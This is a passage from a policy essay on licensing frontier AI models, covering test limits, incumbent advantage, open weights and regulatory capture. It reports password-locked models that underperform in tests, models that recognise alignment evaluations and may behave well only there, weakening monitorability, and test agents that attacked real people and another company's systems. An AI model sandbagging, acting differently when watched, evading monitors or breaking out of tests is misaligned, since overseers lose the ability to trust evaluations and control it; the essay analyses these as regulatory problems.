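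*Certified Safe* also takes up a warning from *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter (who wrote a history of the FDA's power) and Carson Ezell. They warn that regulators may set standards on the false assumption that future harms can't be much worse than past ones. Even a complete list of dangers to test for could fail, because dangers can combine. For example, a model might pass separate tests of its ability to hack and to deceive people, but still be dangerous when it does both together.

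Developers could also cheat on safety tests. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could submit one model for testing and release another. Researchers have also shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it acts less capable than it is unless someone enters a password. Regulators would need a technical way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and *Certified Safe* suggests that no one has a reliable one yet. Regulators learned about Volkswagen's software when an employee defied his supervisors and told them, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers.

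One advantage for the regulator, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that drug companies earn most from their newest products and so need to stay on good terms with the agency that will approve the next one. The same should hold for AI developers, whose models fall behind within about a year. But a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead would have much less reason to care about later approvals.

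The author is less worried about putting numbers on risk, and calls that problem blurry, because a regulator might not need numbers. It could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, provided the risk was already below a clearly unacceptable level. The regulator would still need at least a rough estimate to tell whether a model's risk was below that level.

### A product without a fixed use

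Drug approval works in what Carpenter and Ezell, quoted in *Certified Safe*, call "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". They think AI fits that world badly. A drug trial gives a set dose to patients with one disease and compares them with similar patients who didn't get it. The FDA can also draw on a century of experience with drugs that did harm. A frontier model has no set dose, and few comparable models came before it.

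*Certified Safe* replies that developers could collect a lot of data quickly by running models in closed test environments. This helps less than it might seem to, because even a million test runs cover only situations that testers thought of, which may not include those that arise after release. Drug trials have less of this problem because they sample the kind of patients who will later take the drug.

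Guha and colleagues argue that tests before sale work best when they resemble real use. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but even they can mislead, since dummies modeled on men may have left women less well protected. A model such as GPT-4 is "taskless", because its developer trains it on broad patterns in text and doesn't know what people will do with it. That makes it hard for a regulator to decide which uses to test.

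Approval can work for AI that has a specific task. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995. If a program looks for one disease in one kind of scan, the regulator can compare its answers with the correct diagnoses. Even a program that does well on this test may do worse in another hospital or with different patients.

Their objection is strong against a license that would require a model to be accurate, fair and harmless in every use, but weaker against one that covers only catastrophic risks. The regulator then has to predict only the main ways the model could kill a great many people, which is a much shorter list than everything millions of people might do with it. Romney's 2024 framework listed four. However, such a license guarantees nothing about ordinary harms, and it still misses catastrophes that nobody listed.

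Tests also need to compare people who use the model with people who use ordinary sources. A 2023 class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attracted wide press coverage because chatbots had given students without scientific training an outline of how someone might start a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. This finding is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but tests of those models still need the same comparison.

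Raman and colleagues likewise advise measuring increases in risk against an appropriate base case, and the choice of base case can decide the result. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the previous model did. Each increase is small, but after five models a successful attack is about 61% more likely than at the start. To notice this, a regulator would have to compare every new model with the same starting point.

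Regulators also have to decide which updates to a model need a new license. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers would release a new generation every one to two years. Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026 alone, and developers also adjust models already in use. As Guha and colleagues note, an update can fix a bug or change how a model behaves. Requiring a new license for every update would leave dangerous bugs in place while developers wait, but if no update needs one, a developer can get a cautious model approved and loosen it later.

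The FDA has begun letting medical device makers include a plan for certain future updates in their original application, so they don't have to reapply for each one. These plans don't cover using a device in a new setting or for new patients. A similar plan for a frontier model could cover repairs to its safeguards but not, say, connecting it to laboratory equipment.

Guha and colleagues suggest trying such rules in supervised pilot programs before making licenses compulsory. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short summary of their article, estimates that setting up an agency and its testing standards would take "months, if not years". That is a reason to start developing the standards before passing a law that depends on them.

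### Evidence from 2026

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. For stronger models, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards were effective or that the model would not use its abilities to do serious harm, and they said nobody yet knew how to show this reliably. By late 2026, leading developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe by hacking, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

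Arguments about safeguards often rely on monitoring, in which a second AI system reads an agent's reasoning and actions and tries to stop it before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before release, has tracked how well this works. Many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some of them faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). If one model's safety case puts the chance of monitoring failure at 10%, that estimate could therefore be too low for the next model, even if the developer hasn't changed its monitoring software.

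The argument that a model will not choose to do harm is even harder to support. In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release Claude model had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Passing such a test may therefore show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves well only in tests. Engineers had to program Volkswagen's cars to behave differently in emissions tests, but a model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. The model's suspicion that it was being tested isn't evidence that it was hiding anything, since it may have behaved the same way without that suspicion. A high rate of suspicion also matters little if the model is just as suspicious during real work, because it would then behave the same way in both.

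In the earlier worked example, passing a test that caught 90% of dangerous models lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 5% to about 0.6%, which was low enough for release. If half of the dangerous models recognized the test and behaved well during it, the test would catch only 45% of them. The chance that a model was dangerous after passing would then be about 3.1%, three times the limit. No one knows whether half is the right share, so we don't have the error rate needed for the calculation.

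A model that suspects it is being tested might also do badly on purpose in tests of ability. Testers can check for this by training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its performance jumps. They have no equally good way to find out what a model would do when it thought nobody was watching, but they can disguise their tests as ordinary work, or the regulator can allow a small release and check the records of real use.

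More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most testing.

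Even a government body that specializes in this work had a serious accident. A regulator could make such tests safer by cutting off the model's internet access, but a model that fails to break into a mock network offline might still succeed with internet access.

Testing methods are also still changing. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how frontier models are evaluated. A licensing statute that named particular tests would soon be out of date. The 1962 drug amendments lasted because Congress specified a kind of evidence and left the details to experts, but by then experts largely agreed on what a good drug trial looked like.

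### Which dangers testers can rule out

Testers can rule out frequent faults in a defined use with fair confidence. If a model answers 3,000 representative medical questions without a dangerous mistake, its rate of such mistakes is probably below one in 1,000. This method works for bias, invented facts and bad advice, provided the questions resemble those people will ask and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

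Tests can show that some models lack a dangerous ability. The best evidence is that a model still fails by a wide margin after experts have trained it on the task, given it good tools and worked on it for weeks. Many small models would easily meet this standard. A frontier model may too, for some dangers, but the margin shrinks with each new generation.

When a model has a dangerous ability, testers can only measure how well its safeguards hold. They might report that ten skilled people spent a month trying to get help with a weapon and failed. That would be useful evidence for a release to vetted customers, but much weaker evidence for a release to a billion people, some of whom will be more skilled or persistent than the testers. It would be almost useless for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

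Nobody can now show with much confidence that a highly capable agent will never act against its developer's wishes. Developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Nor can anyone confidently rule out failures that happen once in millions of uses, or dangers that nobody has thought of. Raman and colleagues add slow social harms, such as the decline of democratic norms, which no test before release could detect.

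A law that required developers to disprove all of these dangers would ban frontier models, as the critics say. Legislators could avoid that by asking for different proof where direct proof is impossible. For example, a developer that can't show that its agent would never try to break into other computers might show that the agent can't reach any from where it runs. That claim would need testing too, because OpenAI also believed in July that its agents were isolated.

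## The advantage licensing gives to established companies

Writing a safety case, hiring expert testers and answering a regulator's questions cost a small developer about as much as a large one. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project and 200% to the cost of a $10 million one. When a rule costs newcomers proportionally more like this, the edge it gives established companies is called incumbent advantage.

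An agency that required the same tests of every applicant would favor established companies even if its staff were free of industry influence. Critics of licensing often confuse this advantage with regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would not remove the advantage.

### What approval costs a newcomer

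The $20 million figure is invented, but medical device makers report similar costs. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies. The FDA's lighter review, for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones, cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Full approval, which generally requires clinical evidence, cost $75 million. Companies have some reason to exaggerate in a survey about regulation, so the true figures may be lower.

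The gap widens as a company submits more models, because it can reuse some of what it has already paid for. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million goes to reusable things, such as a testing team and secure computers, and the other $5 million is specific to the model. A company that submits four models a year then pays $35 million, or $8.75 million per model, while a newcomer with one model pays the full $20 million.

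Waiting for a license can cost a developer more than the safety tests do. A newcomer that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $30 million during a six-month review, and it must raise that money from investors who don't know whether it will get the license. An established company has to wait too, but its previous model keeps earning money. Frontier models fall behind within about a year, so a six-month review may take up half the time a new model has to win customers.

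### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the theory for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Raising rivals' costs can pay off at once, even if all the rivals stay in the market, whereas a price war costs the dominant firm money at first and pays off only if rivals leave. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

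In their model, small firms with higher costs sell less, so the price rises. Let *m* be the amount a rule adds to the small firms' cost of serving one more customer, and *k* the dominant firm's share of the market. Let *e* be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and *s* the percentage by which small firms expand when it does. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

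*m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *k*)*s*))

The rule is profitable for the dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose the firm has 60% of the market, the price elasticity of demand is 1, the elasticity of small firms' supply is 2, and the rule costs small firms an extra $9 per customer. The price then rises by $4, so the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $4 per customer.

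The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs applies only partly to licensing. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with each customer. The cost of getting a license is mostly fixed. A small company that has already paid it has no reason to serve fewer customers, so the cost protects incumbents mainly by keeping other companies out or driving them into bankruptcy. A duty to monitor how every customer uses a model would impose a variable cost, so the theory would fit it better.

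Established companies gain this advantage whether or not they asked for the rule. Intent matters in antitrust law, but a small company pays the same $20 million whatever its larger competitors wanted. Salop and Scheffman's antitrust test for whether raising rivals' costs harms the public also leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and protecting those people is the main reason for licensing AI.

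### The critics of 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, made the best-known case against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought it would be unenforceable because people who meant harm would train models without a license. The government could watch data centers for large training runs, but training a model to any given capability kept getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

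They also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build state-of-the-art models, which would create other dangers. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. A job applicant rejected by one employer might be rejected by every employer if they all use the same hiring program. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say to most of the public.

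A licensing law could be unenforceable against criminal groups and still threaten competition, because a startup with investors, an office and a bank account will obey it. The public would then lose the startup's competition and still face the criminals' model. How bad this would be depends on how many lawbreakers could afford to train a dangerous model, and at the frontier in 2026 the number is probably still very small.

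The enforcement argument has otherwise held up fairly well, since a regulator looking for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. But supporters of licensing can accept that it would gain only a few years. Those years could matter a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to show that an agent is safe, or governments used them to prepare for engineered diseases.

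*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, by the entrepreneur and researcher Howard (2023), makes a more sweeping argument based on two possible futures. The essay began as a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' licensing proposal. If AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous, Howard argues, licensing is unnecessary and may hand a few companies a valuable market, an outcome he says "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives the full models to a few companies and governments, while everyone else gets a restricted service such as a chatbot.

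People with full access could adapt a model, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. Others would then try to get the models by stealing them, bribing people or taking over the organizations that hold them. Howard calls licensing "a potent centralization force", because a newcomer would need permission even to develop a model as good as the best existing ones.

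This is the strongest form of the competition argument because it applies most to the very case that worries supporters of licensing. If a model could help someone seize power, it matters a great deal who holds it, and a safety test doesn't determine that. But the gap Howard feared opened without any licensing law. By late 2026, Anthropic had internal models well ahead of anything it sold. Licensing might widen such a gap by keeping competitors out, but a law that covered internal use would also let at least one outside body see those models, which the public can't do now.

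Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of models but not their development. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would protect equipment such as DNA printers directly. He reasoned that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates that view, because the agents involved were taking part in a developer's own test. Howard could reply that running agents in a test is a use. But a law on uses would then have to cover developers' internal tests, which would make it much less different from a development license.

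More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including Meta's Yann LeCun, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Narayanan. It warns that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation can lead to concentrations of power", and asks for lower barriers to entry for new companies. The statement never mentions licenses, though people cite it against licensing, and the signers acknowledge that they disagree about how developers should release open models. It is good evidence of widespread worry about concentrated power, but only weak evidence about any particular bill.

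### Open weights and a license the regulator can revoke

Most licensing schemes rely on the developer keeping control of its model after release, so that it can report harms and stop offering the model if the agency withdraws approval. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do both. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies or switch them off, so revoking its license would only stop it from publishing more.

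Requiring safeguards also favors companies that keep their models closed. Howard notes that an open model could have the same training and data as an approved closed one and still not offer the same guarantees, because anyone can retrain it for another purpose. He compares models to computers and pens, whose makers don't have to show that nobody will ever misuse them.

A regulator could respond by refusing every open-weight model above the threshold, but that would ban many harmless ones. Exempting them all would let a developer avoid the law by publishing a model that the regulator had refused to let it sell. The regulator could instead make a single permanent decision before publication, assuming that users will remove every safeguard and train the model further. It could allow publication if the model still couldn't give serious help with a weapon. Romney's 2024 framework allowed something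 similar, since low-risk models could qualify for open release.

Even this would favor companies that sell access to closed models. They could begin with a few customers, rely on safeguards and fix problems later, while an open developer would have to show at the outset that its model lacked the dangerous ability. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk. But universities and startups often build on open models because they can't afford to train their own, and they would lose more from a refusal than a large developer would. That loss belongs in *B*, the benefit of releasing a safe model, in the earlier comparison of false approval and false refusal.

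The regulator would also have to decide whether people who adapt a licensed open model need their own licenses. Requiring licenses might force thousands of small developers to apply for approval that costs far more than the adaptation, but without that requirement someone could legally give a harmless model a dangerous skill. A sensible rule might exempt minor changes and require approval for large amounts of further training, though the regulator would have trouble finding out who had done that training.

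### Drug rules and company size

No country has licensed frontier models for long enough to show how licensing affects competition among developers, so the best evidence comes from medicine. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) used trends in the productivity of British drug research to isolate the effect of FDA rules on American companies. Small companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest became only moderately less productive and apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. Thomas measured size by research spending, so the result concerns companies that were trying to invent drugs.

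American rules may have affected the British figures too, a problem that also came up in the debate over Peltzman's estimate. That would more easily make the total effect harder to measure than explain why small companies did so much worse than large ones.

Large drug companies have also received faster decisions from the FDA. To find out why, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues studied 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 (*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, 2004). Unlike nearly all earlier studies, theirs included drugs that the FDA had not approved. They found no consistent support for the idea that political influence, measured partly by companies' lobbying budgets, led to quicker approval.

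They traced as much as 70% of the large companies' advantage to two other causes. The FDA moved faster on the first drugs for a disease, when patients were pressing hardest for a treatment, and it moved faster for companies it was familiar with. Familiarity alone accounted for 30% to 55%. The FDA can't easily repair its reputation after approving a dangerous drug, so it waits until it is confident. It needs less time with a company whose methods it knows, even if that company's safety record is slightly below average.

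Even an honest AI agency would probably review models from familiar developers faster. The largest developers already work with government testers, and their staff would know what a reviewer wanted to see. A newcomer with an equally safe model might wait months longer only because nobody at the agency had dealt with it before. The advantage may not be permanent, since Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by Olson that found it had disappeared at the FDA in more recent years.

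Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she reports that the first company to enter a new device category spent 34% longer in review than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months. She roughly estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, which is consistent with their having less money to cover a delay.

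In frontier AI, slow first reviews could partly work against established companies. Large companies are usually the first to reach a new capability, so they would go through the slow first review, and smaller companies could follow once the agency knew what to ask. But a small company with a new kind of model would face the slow review itself. Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with approval times, but that approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. An AI agency that published its standards before the first application would spare newcomers some of the delay without lowering those standards.

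### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers studied the reverse case, in which the FDA moved medical devices to lighter rules. Class III devices generally need full approval, Class II devices usually need only the lighter review, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. The FDA moved soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, for example, and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I.

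He compared each group of devices whose rules were relaxed with similar devices whose rules stayed the same, before and after the change. The two sets of devices had followed similar trends in the decade before the changes. Companies could not easily have planned around the changes because the timing was hard to predict. The change for contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade. He also repeated the analysis with three different comparison groups.

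After a type of device moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices increased by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison. Entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose 600%, from about one new company every ten years to about seven for a typical type of device. The companies with the least experience of FDA review submitted roughly 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced. This is what one would expect if requiring approval had mostly held back newcomers.

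Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on entry, with 72% more new companies filing patents. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Rogers used an AI model to match devices to procedures. When he used matches made by human coders instead, the estimated fall was about 13%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Rogers's results on safety support licensing less than one might expect. Moving devices from Class III to Class II brought no consistent change in serious injuries, although his preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalizations. After the move from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. He attributes this mainly to lawsuits, because companies could no longer defend themselves in court by citing their compliance with the stricter rules. Large companies, which had the most to lose, improved more than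 small ones. Safety didn't improve when the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices that already lacked this legal protection, which supports his explanation.

Dropping approval for frontier models might not have the same result. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices that it already considered relatively safe, and their makers could usually pay for the injuries the devices caused. Rogers estimates that relaxing the rules made devices less safe unless they had been in use for about 30 years (Class III) or 63 years (Class II). No frontier model has been in use for nearly that long. His results on market entry are a much better guide, because they show how many companies an expensive review can keep out.

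### Exempting small developers

Licensing would reach smaller companies over time, although the usual reply is that the compute threshold would exempt them. The threshold has to fall for the law to keep covering the same capability, and each reduction brings in developers with smaller budgets. The exemption would have covered nearly every company in 2023, and at 10²⁶ operations it largely still would.

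Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, approval costs $20 million, and training costs fall in proportion to the computation required.

| Years from now | Training cost, falling threefold a year | Approval as a share of it | Training cost, falling sixfold a year | Approval as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 20% | $100 million | 20% |
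| 1 | $33 million | 60% | $17 million | 120% |
| 2 | $11 million | 180% | $2.8 million | 720% |

Within two years, approval costs more than the model. If the regulator keeps the threshold where it is, equally dangerous models avoid review, and if it lowers the threshold, small developers may be unable to pay for approval. The regulator could reduce this burden by making later approvals cheaper. A newcomer whose model was no more capable than one already approved might rely on some of the earlier evidence, much as device makers can under the lighter review. It would still have to test its own safeguards and its model's behavior, since equally capable models can behave quite differently.

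Legislators could instead exempt companies by size, as the July FRONTIER Act did for some duties. That protects newcomers better but has less to do with danger, because a model isn't safer just because its developer has little revenue. It can also discourage growth. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) studied France, where many labor rules apply once a company has 50 employees. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size, apparently because companies near the limit have a reason not to grow past it. An AI startup just below a revenue limit would have a similar reason to turn customers away.

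The government could also help small companies by paying for their tests. But one argument for making developers pay was that it discourages them from submitting models they know are dangerous, and a subsidy weakens that deterrent. A loan that the developer repays from later sales might preserve more of the deterrent, as long as the developer still owed the money if the regulator refused the model.

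### When training is already expensive

Another reply is that the cost of training already keeps newcomers out, so a license would add little. Howard himself put that cost at around $100 million for GPT-4. An extra $20 million for approval would be a burden, but it probably wouldn't determine whether a newcomer could compete, and it would be minor for a billion-dollar project.

For companies that train the largest models from scratch, the cost of getting approval is small compared with the cost of training. But approval could easily be the largest expense for companies that adapt an open-weight model or train a small model on a large one's answers, because they avoid most of the training cost. Licensing can also do more harm to competition when there are few competitors. If only five companies can afford to build frontier models, a rule that discourages a sixth does more damage than the same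 rule would in an industry with 500.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were only months behind the best closed models. This weakens the claim that an American license would give a few American companies control of AI. If one of those companies raised its prices, many customers could switch to a free model that was nearly as good, and a startup could build its product on that model without training its own.

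Competition from Chinese open models also weakens the case for licensing, because an American regulator can't stop a company in China from publishing its model online. American developers of open models would bear the cost of approval while their Chinese competitors would not. Congress could treat the two more equally by prohibiting American companies from using or hosting unlicensed foreign models. But that would also remove the competition that had kept American incumbents' prices down, and anyone willing to break the law could still download the files. Licensing would still have some effect, because closed models are some months ahead of open ones, and the newest would need a license before anyone could download an equivalent.

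### Whether a license wins customers

Supporters also argue that approval can help newcomers by making buyers trust them. A well-known company can rely on its reputation, but a hospital might refuse to buy from a two-year-old startup, however good its product, unless someone independent had checked it. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, a rule that raises costs and prices without raising demand makes firms and consumers together worse off, but a rule that makes people more willing to buy may leave them better off even at a higher price.

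Medical devices provide some evidence for this. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American rules with the European Union's looser ones. Testing reduced buyers' uncertainty but made entry slower and more expensive. When they weighed these effects in an economic model, they could not distinguish American policy from the best possible one, and they found that Europe could benefit from more testing. Rogers's results point the other way, since new companies rushed in when the FDA relaxed its rules. Both results could hold if buyers learn most from tests of new and risky devices, because Rogers studied established types, which doctors already understood.

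Frontier models are new, so buyers could learn a lot from an official test. But a license helps a newcomer win over buyers only if it covers what they care about. The strongest argument for licensing AI is that it would protect people who never bought the product, such as those an engineered disease could harm. A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants to know which makes fewer medical mistakes, and it would learn nothing about that from a license that covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

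## Who would control the licensing agency

An agency that can keep a frontier model off the market holds a power worth billions of dollars to the companies it regulates. Hawley worried in May 2023 that those companies would end up running the agency. Politicians might want the power too. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has held back three leading models without any licensing law.

### What counts as capture

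*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This is narrower than the common usage, which often covers any rule that suits a big company. Anyone who alleges capture should offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Showing that a company had a motive or profited is not enough. The fixed costs of getting a license could therefore help Google or OpenAI without either company having captured regulation.

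The most visible way for developers to capture the agency is to lobby over its rules, for example for a compute threshold so high that few models reach it. An agency that can't test a model without its developer's help may also come to see the risks as the developer does. *Law Proofing the Future* considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they don't understand the technology ask experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that all of this can happen without corruption.

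Staff also move between government and industry. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to anger it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions without noticing. Such moves are hard to avoid in AI because there are so few experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on carrying out SB 53, and its contributors include people who have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services. These moves suggest that a licensing agency would find few experts without ties to a developer, though they aren't evidence that anyone broke a rule.

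Critics of AI licensing usually think of regulatory capture as established companies using rules to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think the more plausible cases in recent decades have involved weak rules and enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. A captured AI agency might require tests that a small company can't afford, or tests that hardly any dangerous model would fail.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, it would do better without the regulation or with a completely new system. The earlier worked example can show how much capture would make a licensing agency useless. Of 1,000 models, 5% are dangerous. Each dangerous model released does 99 units of harm, and each safe one brings 1 unit of benefit. Without licensing, every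 model is released and the net benefit is −4,000. An honest agency using the better test raises it to +360. If companies persuade the agency to approve a tenth of the models that fail, the net benefit falls to −76, which is worse than releasing nothing but far better than releasing everything.

If only 0.5% of the models are dangerous, the total is +500 without a license and +846 with an honest agency. If the agency protected established companies by refusing more than about 41% of the models that passed the test, the public would be better off without it. These totals leave out the cost of the tests and of the agency itself. People who think frontier models are probably safe should therefore worry more about an agency that excludes newcomers, while those who think the models are dangerous could accept a fairly badly captured agency, as long as it still stopped some of the models that failed.

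### Stigler's argument

The best-known argument that industries acquire regulation for themselves comes from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter about it. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The state can do something that no company can, which is to compel or forbid things without people's consent.
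2. Companies can profit from this power. They often prefer control over who enters the market to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would arrive to share the cash.
3. Most people who pay for such a favor lose too little to fight it. Voters have to judge hundreds of policies at once, so it rarely pays them to study one.
4. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents.

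Stigler concludes that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. His example of such a benefit is the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckons that refiners would have been just as happy with half that amount in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

Stigler's statistical evidence is much weaker than his conclusion. He found that in the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. These three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities,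 but more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

The theory also gives mixed predictions about AI. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into getting favorable laws, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI. But he expected organized customers to resist. For example, states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, apparently because livestock farmers didn't want to pay more. Many of the AI companies' customers are large businesses, which would have the motive and the money to oppose a rule that raised prices.

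The people an AI catastrophe might kill are much harder to organize, because each faces a small, uncertain risk and most will never study a licensing bill. If Stigler is right about why voters lose, safety rules that are too weak seem at least as likely as rules that shut out competitors.

### How an honest agency can look captured

Stigler advised economists to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. If a regulation benefits large companies, they probably wanted it. Sam Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug amendments, later took a less absolute view. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still favor large companies, because they can better afford to comply.

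Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, uses a mathematical model to show that large companies can get faster approvals even from an agency that has no wish to favor them. The agency, modeled on the FDA, protects its reputation for safety by reviewing a product until the estimated danger is low enough that waiting for more evidence is no longer worthwhile.

An agency learns about companies as well as products. Let *V* be its uncertainty about a product's danger when the review begins, measured as a variance, and let σ² be the amount of random noise in the test results. After a review of length *t*, the remaining uncertainty is

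1 / (1/*V* + *t*/σ²)

Suppose *V* is 2 for a company the agency has never dealt with and 1 for a familiar one, and σ² is 6, with time measured in months. The agency then needs nine months to reduce its uncertainty about the unfamiliar company's product to 0.5, but only six months for the familiar company's. The agency has less reason to wait when it is less uncertain, so the familiar company tends to get approval sooner.

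The model also favors the first products for a given disease. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each drug helps half of those who take it. The first drug helps 50,000 people. The second helps 25,000 of those who still have no treatment, and the third 12,500. Fewer patients are pressing for each new drug, so the agency can take longer over it. Large companies often get to a new market first and so benefit more. (Stern found the opposite pattern in medical devices, where the first company in a category waited longest, so this result may not carry over to every product.)

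Several observations could distinguish this honest favoritism from capture. If Carpenter is right, large companies' advantage should shrink or disappear once researchers account for how many products each company has already submitted. A company's safety record should also affect how fast it gets approval. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients have organized, whereas under capture it would depend on how well producers have organized. The later study of 766 drugs fits his account fairly well, since familiarity explained a good part of the large companies' advantage and lobbying budgets had no consistent effect.

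An AI agency could make the same check possible by publishing how long each decision took and how many applications the developer had already made. But Carpenter warns that capture and familiarity can also reinforce each other. With so few frontier developers, researchers might need many years of data to separate the two.

### What policy experts reported

Evidence on how AI companies influence policy is limited because most lobbying happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, tried to get around this by interviewing policy experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, with a current and a former congressional staffer, five people from academia and research organizations, six from American civil society, and four from European and British think tanks. They did not contact anyone then working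 for a company developing general-purpose models.

The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were trying to shape it, and what those companies wanted. Interviewees then saw a table of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss | 15 |
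| Advocacy, or taking a direct part in policymaking | 13 |
| Influence on academics, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to high-status people and companies | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

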